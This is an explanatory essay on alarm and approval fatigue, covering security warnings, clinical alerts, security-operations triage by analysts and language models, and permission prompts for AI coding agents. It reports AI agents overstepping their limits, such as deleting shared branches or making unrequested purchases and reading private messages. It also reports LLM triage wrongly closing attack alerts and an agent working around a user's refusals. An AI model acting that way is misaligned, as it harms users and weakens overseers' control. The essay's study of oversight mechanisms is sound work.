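The forbidden apps never did any harm, so the students could also have learned to distrust the warnings. Vance and colleagues point out that the apps were equally harmless in both groups. Distrust therefore can't easily explain the 21-point difference between the groups, which fits habituation much better. Distrust or boredom with the assignment may explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings.

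Changing the appearance seems to slow the decline without stopping it. If the rate among students who saw changing warnings had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached 55% after about nine weeks instead of three. The software used 16 designs and switched to a new set every four days, so maintaining the effect for years might take a lot of designs.

### Warnings that look like ordinary notifications

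People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen, if it resembles something they dismiss every day. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification reported their score and they had to click "continue". A single security warning appeared in place of a notification, either after the first picture or after 14 notifications.

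One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked almost the same as the notification. Based on the published odds, about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% after 14 notifications. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked different from the notification, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

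To test whether people were just getting tired or faster at the task, the researchers showed some participants an unfamiliar picture instead of a warning. They responded to it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. However, the two messages that looked different also contained different requests, and few people accepted them at any point, so appearance may not be the only reason for the contrast.

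A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. Habituation carried over in these too, and a different appearance or way of responding reduced it. Software companies usually try to make all their messages look alike, which helps people learn a program but may weaken its rare security warnings.

### When doctors are right to override an alert

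Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug interactions. Doctors override, or go ahead despite, 49–96% of alerts, according to a 2006 review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

Many overrides are correct because the doctor knows something the software does not. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may have decided that the benefit is worth the risk. But some overrides have led to serious injuries and deaths. The same override rate can result from doctors rejecting useless alerts or missing dangerous ones, so someone has to review a sample of the overrides to find out which is happening.

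Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts. They accepted so few drug alerts that the researchers could not clearly determine what affected acceptance of them.

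Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, but the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received them about the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

These results do not rule out overload, since the number of patients in a year does not measure how rushed a doctor was when the reminder appeared. They also do not prove fatigue, because acceptance can fall even when clinicians read every reminder. If they had time to act on only a fixed number per visit, going from the typical 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%. Repeated reminders also lower the rate, because a doctor who has rejected a reminder for good reason will probably reject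 it again.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months. Response peaked early and then fell for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. However, these clinicians already received thousands of similar reminders. If habituation carries over as it did in the Batman experiment, their response to the new ones may have been weak from the first day. In another study Ancker and colleagues cite, response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

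### Interrupting only when it matters

The simplest way to reduce repeated alerts is to stop showing a doctor the same alert about the same patient unless something has changed. Hospitals can also remove alerts that are rarely useful. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital removed such alerts.

As with bedside alarms, the override rate can fall just because there are fewer useless alerts. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even though they respond to those 50 the same way as before.

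Another option is to interrupt users only for the most serious alerts and show the others unobtrusively on the page. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that such tiered alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies. The same is true of software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and suppresses them. Suppressing alerts this way needs particular care, because a doctor may be ignoring one that matters.

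When a warning appears also affects whether people read it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

Google took a similar approach to unencrypted websites, where an attacker can read or alter what a person sends and receives. For years, Chrome showed "Not secure" in the address bar only after the page had opened. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that in October 2026 the browser began asking all users for permission before connecting to these sites.

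By then such sites were rare. The encrypted share of page visits had grown from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly, and it does not show it for private addresses such as a home router's settings page. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Seeing so few warnings should slow habituation, although the published results do not include how many people heeded them.

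A change in a browser's rules can still cause a burst of warnings. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an older type of key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). If many site owners miss the deadline, people will see warnings on sites they have used safely for years.

### Requiring an action

Designers sometimes add extra clicks to make people think, but this does not seem to work well. In 2013, Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, and 85% of those who reached the last step went ahead. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

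An unusual action might interrupt the habit better. Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings* describes Vance's suggestions, such as a special swipe or smashing virtual glass with a hammer. The 2025 experiments support using a different action for security warnings, but that action would probably become routine too if people had to do it several times a day.

Some hospitals require doctors to give a reason before they override a severe alert. This makes them pause, and reviewers can use the reasons to find alerts that are usually wrong. But if the New York clinicians had been required to give a reason for every drug alert they overrode, each would have written about 1,000 a year, and many would probably have started entering the same few words every time.

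## Sorting security alerts

Each of the New York clinicians got about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The people in a large organization's security operations centre can get that many alerts in an hour. This team collects security alerts from across the organization, decides which ones matter and responds to attacks.

### From detection rule to investigation

Computers and network equipment keep logs of events such as logins, downloads and connections. Security software checks these logs against detection rules that describe suspicious activity, such as one machine contacting hundreds of others within seconds, and raises an alert when events match a rule. A first-tier analyst looks up what else the machine and its user were doing, then either closes the alert or passes it to more experienced colleagues. Security teams call this first decision triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point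 out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so closing an alert about a real attack can have the same effect as never detecting it.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe one attack at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, the attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, and no rule detected it. Two minutes later the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds, which set off the first alert. By 7:11 the attack had set off 1,101 alerts, and an analyst recognised it and cut the server off. About an hour later, the team confirmed that a file the attacker had downloaded was malicious. It took until 23 December to get a copy of the server for a full investigation.

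About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the network on five days and set off five alerts. Nothing distinguished these alerts from the thousands of others about scanning.

### Why most alerts are harmless

Attacks are extremely rare among the events a network logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more log entries and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

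Axelsson also expected staff to learn to ignore alerts when many were false, even if there were few enough to check them all. This was a guess based on studies of industrial plants, since nobody had tested it in computer security. The guess may be too pessimistic where checking is easy, because the students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment kept checking alarms that were false nine times out of ten.

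Attackers can also add to the alarm load on purpose. In some of the older break-ins at the Illinois centre, they flooded the network with traffic to distract the security team.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often gave false positives. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one centre. The interviews showed that analysts used "false positive" both for false alarms and for what they call benign triggers, meaning correct detections of activity that the organization accepts. At one centre, a rule that searched network traffic for "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data, raised a false alarm whenever a customer's shop sold a kind of folding table. The benign triggers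 included alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many companies knew about and had decided to keep.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "false positives" were benign triggers. Managers helped to recruit the participants, so they may not be typical, and nobody counted the alerts. Yang and colleagues did count them. These are the Illinois centre's network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022:

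| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The database break-in accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the first row. Two other successful attacks produced the remaining 13, in a period with 14.4 million alerts. The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums because Yang and colleagues counted only the clear cases. The unknown alerts could include undiscovered attacks.

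About 2.6 million of the benign triggers were mostly reports that the monitoring software had failed to write a log. Security analysts have no action to take on these alerts, so they would fail the test that engineers apply in alarm rationalization. The centre could send them to maintenance staff, which would remove up to 18% of all alerts. Other benign triggers take much more work to identify, such as those from scanning programs that other departments or members of the security team had set up without documenting them.

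Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Each member would have needed more than 25 hours a day to spend one minute on each alert in an equal share.

The centre's network alerts also missed some attacks, a problem that fewer alerts would not have solved. They revealed seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users, other people or other tools discovered the remaining four. The centre is unusual because it lets researchers around the world connect to its computers. The data exclude alerts from software on individual machines.

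Surveys by companies that sell security products are much weaker evidence. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper about an automatic triage system, cites industry reports estimating that 40–45% of alerts are false positives. Yang and colleagues' conference slides cite a survey in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt their team was overwhelmed. A company that sells a remedy has a reason to publish high figures, and respondents usually estimate the share of false positives from memory. They may also disagree about what a false positive is. At the Illinois centre, someone who counted everything except successful attacks would report 99.99%, while someone who counted only mistaken detections could report a figure close to zero.

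### How well people triage

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but dismissing every case would have scored 67%, because four of the six were false positives. On the two real threats, they gave 19 correct answers out of 24, wrongly dismissed four and left one blank.

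Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, the alert was set off by developers' ordinary work, which a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alert, but only one explained why it was harmless. Some said it had just felt normal. An analyst who closes alerts because they feel normal may also close one for an attack that resembles everyday traffic, and can't tell an engineer how to correct the rule that triggers the false alerts.

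Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment list. They apparently had trouble finding it in the time available. The exercise did not test alarm fatigue, because participants had six cases in half an hour, two of them real, rather than thousands of alerts with hardly any attacks among them.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack from press reports and outside analyses in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

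The attackers reportedly got into Target's network on 12 November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month they had put card-stealing software on most of Target's tills. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed software to send the stolen data out, and a FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts about the same server. It raised more when the attackers updated their software around midnight on 2 December. Data left the network for about two weeks. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, from the Department of Justice.

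According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security team in Bangalore picked up an alert and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

The public evidence does not establish that alarm fatigue caused this failure, although Alahmadi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both introduce their research with the case. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff wrote only that the team might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". They did not report how many alerts the team received, how many were false or whether the team had become less responsive.

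Target's security team had also turned off a feature that would have deleted the malicious software automatically. DataBreaches.net's *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that, according to experts who spoke to Reuters, most FireEye customers did the same because wrong deletions could interrupt email and web traffic. Turning the feature off could be a sign of distrust, but a company can reasonably do so and still intend to read every alert.

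Habituation cannot explain the response in Bangalore, where staff noticed the alert and escalated it. Target had installed FireEye only months before, so the Minneapolis team had little time to tire of its alerts, although alerts from other tools may already have fatigued them. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", did not indicate that payment cards were at risk, so even a new analyst might have underestimated it. Staff may also have been confused about which team was responsible. The Senate staff did not have the alert records or analyst interviews needed to tell these explanations apart.

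### Tuning rules

A centre can tune a rule by changing its threshold or adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. About 2.7 million of the Illinois centre's benign triggers came from outside companies that tested its defences with its agreement. An exclusion for those companies' addresses would remove these alerts, but it would also hide an attacker who had broken into one of the companies. A safer exclusion would cover only the agreed tests on the agreed dates and then expire.

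*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. This is unsurprising, because analysts notice useless alerts every day but do not see the ones that old exclusions have suppressed.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of tuning alert rules in a simulated network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The software learned which rules often went off for which users and machines during harmless activity, and suppressed alerts from those combinations. The tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed at the time of tuning, but only 22% of attacks of types added later. Part of this gap probably arose because nobody had written rules for the new types, rather than because alerts were suppressed.

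Software that learns what is normal is also vulnerable because an attacker already in the network can gradually teach it that the attack is normal, as Axelsson pointed out in 2000.

Tuning can also add useful alerts. After someone used a stolen account at the Illinois centre to mine cryptocurrency, the team wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an insider doing it.

### Grouping and ranking

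Of the 1,101 alerts from the database break-in, 1,100 concerned the same server. If the software had combined them into one incident, an analyst could have opened a single item that listed the scanning and password guessing together. Grouping can also reveal an attack when no single alert is convincing. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. "Attack" here probably includes failed attempts, since 592 successful break-ins at one company would be extraordinary.

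Grouping alerts can discard information that investigators need later. The Illinois centre's monitoring software reported a scan of 200 machines as one alert and left out the list of machines, so only 52% of the alerts identified a target. When Yang and colleagues recovered the missing addresses from connection logs, the number of known targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. But the centre keeps those logs for only two years, so a grouped alert should keep a link to every event behind it.

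Ranking puts the most suspicious alerts first for analysts who can't read them all. Canale measured the share of attacks each method found before analysts had to handle more than ten false positives a day. Simple rules found 73% of attacks with no limit, but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Even with a limit of 100 a day, they found only 1%. A system that combined several signals about the same user or machine, and gave less weight to rules that often went off, found 49% within the limit of ten. Linking related users and machines as well raised the share found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems.

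These gains may not last as a network grows. When Canale made the simulated network ten times as large, one of the better methods found 32% of attacks within the limit, down from 62%, because it had to pick them out from ten times as much harmless activity.

Ranking also works badly for attacks that look ordinary. The three most recent attacks at the Illinois centre involved rare combinations of alerts, which would have put them near the top of a list. But seven of the 11 attacks there began with somebody using an existing account, and a login with a stolen password may look like any other login. If analysts never get to the bottom of the list, they will miss low-ranked alerts just as if those alerts had been suppressed.

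### Triage by language models

A language model can do first-tier triage by reading an alert, searching the logs and deciding whether to close it. How well it does this depends heavily on whether somebody has already collected the evidence.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the models received each alert with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 judged 98% of one set of alerts correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96% correctly. On a second set, Claude judged 31 of 35 alerts correctly and missed one of the five attacks. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini judged 75% of the first set and 51% of the second correctly. Its errors were mainly harmless alerts that it treated as attacks.

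Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, search for its own evidence as it triaged 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. They compared five common ways of organizing its work, and all five missed at least 40% of the 225 attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, although it might have searched for the wrong thing. One approach dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when they found something. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

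Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, including about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

However, the test was easier than real work. Two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so someone who knew this could have escalated only the alerts from those rules and missed just 2% of the attack alerts. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.01% at the Illinois centre. If the new system misclassified harmless alerts there at the same rate as in the test, analysts would get about 160 false positives a day, still far fewer than 13,800.

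Newer models make similar mistakes. In Canale's simulation, Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model removed about 90% of false positives, but they also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when it was very confident. In three simulated networks, this reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 detected attacks. Only 25 of those attacks depended on the model's decision, because the rest went to analysts anyway. In three new networks, the system lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on the model's decision.

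These evaluations counted how many alerts reached analysts, but not whether the analysts read them more carefully. Canale also simulated letting software act on the model's verdicts by itself. The software contained 17 attacks, in a median of about nine minutes, and left people six alerts a day to review. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, but containment took about 29 minutes and they had to do 76 reviews a day. The simulated reviewers could not get tired, so real analysts might do worse.

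### Testing with planted attacks

Checking a sample of closed alerts is a poor way to find missed attacks. Even if triage at the Illinois centre had wrongly closed 40% of the alerts from successful attacks, only about one alert in 32,000 would have been such a mistake, and a supervisor who rechecked several hundred would almost certainly have found none.

A centre can instead plant harmless imitations of attacks and see how its analysts handle them. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for doing this and scoring the analysts' reports. It also tests whether the method can detect the difference between two versions of a centre, one of which shows analysts fewer irrelevant alerts.

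For each planted attack, the team should check whether the logs recorded it, whether a rule detected it, whether an exclusion suppressed the alert, and what the first analyst or model decided. The remedy depends on where the attack was missed. For example, a better rule won't help if the logs never recorded the attack. Repeating the same tests after every rule change would reveal an exclusion that hides attacks the centre used to catch.

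The planted attacks should include types that nobody used for tuning, since Canale's tuned rules did much worse on those. There also have to be enough planted attacks, because a centre that detects 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to about 10% of similar ones.

First-tier analysts should not know which attacks are planted, but somebody has to keep a record of them. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking.

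## Asking people to approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. It usually has the same access as its user, so a misunderstanding can do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an example from the company's incident records. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). The agent started deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

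The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask for permission before it acts. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions, because the agent changes a file, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. If most steps need permission, the user must answer many requests. Approval fatigue is alarm fatigue in people who must repeatedly approve software's actions.

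Most alarms respond to some sign of danger, but manual mode requests approval based on the type of action, whether or not anything looks wrong. The predictive value of its requests is therefore little higher than the base rate of dangerous actions.

### What a high approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, gives a figure of 97%. The company thinks many users are approving by reflex.

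The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every request carefully and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do sometimes refuse. But a user may reject a plan just because a different approach would be better, and has less reason to object to a command that runs a test. To measure inattention, researchers need to know how people respond to requests they ought to refuse.

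### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the request's text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may already have been habituated by similar pop-ups at work. Others may have seen no reason to refuse, because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic published the study when it replaced manual approval as the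 default, so it had an interest in the result.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the excessive ones.

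Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. In this group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. The approval rate for the other actions was 32%. Other approvals are harder to defend. In another group, participants received 56 requests to approve actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

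### Whether fewer requests get more attention

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. In one group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. In another, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or was forbidden to act.

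| | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were for excessive actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked, with or without a request | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than people who had to decide every time (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Yan recruited some of the rules group later and did not assign them at random, but the gap was 25 points among the participants who were randomly assigned.

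Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked, so overly permissive rules were not the main reason. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. We cannot tell from the experiment why they approved so many actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

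The group with model screening is a clearer test of attention because everyone in it received requests for all seven excessive actions. They received fewer requests than the people who decided everything, and should have refused a much larger share of them, yet they were no more likely to refuse. People respond more to alarms when a larger share of the alarms are true, but these participants had only a couple of minutes to learn how often they should refuse.

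Cutting the number of requests is therefore not enough to make people examine the rest more carefully. It could still help a programmer who gets hundreds of requests in a session, since even Yan's busiest group had only 18.

### Evidence from everyday use

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them, in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do, and some involved both.

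The 80 reports mostly involve people who no longer received approval requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the volume of requests, though some users may have just wanted the agent to work faster. The 290 reports also cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely report a dangerous action that they noticed and refused. Mistakes by the model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and weaknesses in the surrounding software contributed to those in 218, so better human review was only one of several possible remedies.

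For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

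Of those surveyed, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, but people may overestimate how carefully they read and may fail to recognise risky requests when they skim.

### Removing the need to ask

The designer can start by deciding which requests should exist, as in alarm rationalization. Claude Code's automatic mode has a list of safe actions, such as reading and searching files, that never need approval. It also allows edits inside the project folder without approval, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them.

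Users can write rules that let some commands run without approval, but these are often too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule, according to Anthropic, and many of the rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

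A sandbox restricts which files and network connections an agent can reach, so the agent can work within those limits without asking for approval. In the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. A sandbox around the project might have prevented much of that harm, but would not have protected the project's own files. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as tests that need files from elsewhere. Some programs then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval requests and encourages people to turn the sandbox off.

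Another option is to make mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user.

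However, nobody can undo a password leak, so this system still asks the user for approval before the agent opens sensitive files. The user also has to review the changes at the end, and someone who skims individual requests may skim those changes too.

### Requests that explain the consequences

A request can look harmless because the danger comes from something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains information they wanted to keep back.

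Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
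| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last design stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and linked this statement to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer to four points more.

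More informative requests also take longer to read. At the median times, 100 short requests would take about 27 minutes and 100 of the most informative ones about 55. The volunteers had reason to read closely because half of their requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in 1,000 may soon stop reading the explanations, so detailed requests make most sense for a small number of serious decisions.

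Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should also show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, conclude that people cannot approve every step of long tasks, and that whether an agent stops for a human decision should depend on how risky and reversible the action is. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be supervising the work as a whole instead of judging each step.

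### Automatic review

Claude Code now uses automatic review by default for most individual users. A second model, called a classifier, checks actions that are not on a list of safe actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action. A quick filter first flags anything suspicious, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

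Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by its employees and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

To illustrate these rates, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a base rate invented for this example.

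| Out of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | About 850 | About 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of flagged actions that are dangerous | 1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 810 false alarms but lets one more dangerous action through. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, 68% of the final flags would be correct, compared with about 2% if only one action were dangerous.

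A person could instead review the roughly 860 actions the first filter flags. If that person refused dangerous actions only as often as the paid testers did, they would stop about 1.3 of the ten, compared with 8.3 for the full automatic system.

False alarms are also less of a burden when a person does not have to answer them. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. However, when an agent tries another way, users can be unsure what a refusal means. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on another way without knowing whether it still respected the limits the practitioner had in mind. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

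The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the system missed. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the risk but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a considerably higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

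Newer results are better. In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers and did no worse in longer sessions. After improvements, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false alarm rate with these figures, so the system may be blocking more harmless actions than it did in March.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with automatic review. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

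Adding a human check after the automatic one would have helped little in the August study, because the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers refused only six of those. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems. Someone who checks a few such changes a week, with their own company's systems at stake, may do much better than a paid tester on the fiftieth request of a session.

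## Warning the public and governments about AI hazards

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that people who develop AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. Jones (2026) objected in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that neither had offered evidence, and argued that years of such alarms have made the public suspicious.

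If Jones is right, each warning that passes without a disaster makes people less likely to heed the next one, so anyone who sees a danger should wait for the clearest evidence before raising an alarm. Otherwise, waiting only wastes time. Evidence from other public warnings is mixed. Within months, Ukrainians were responding less to air-raid alerts, but studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond.

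### The case for warning early

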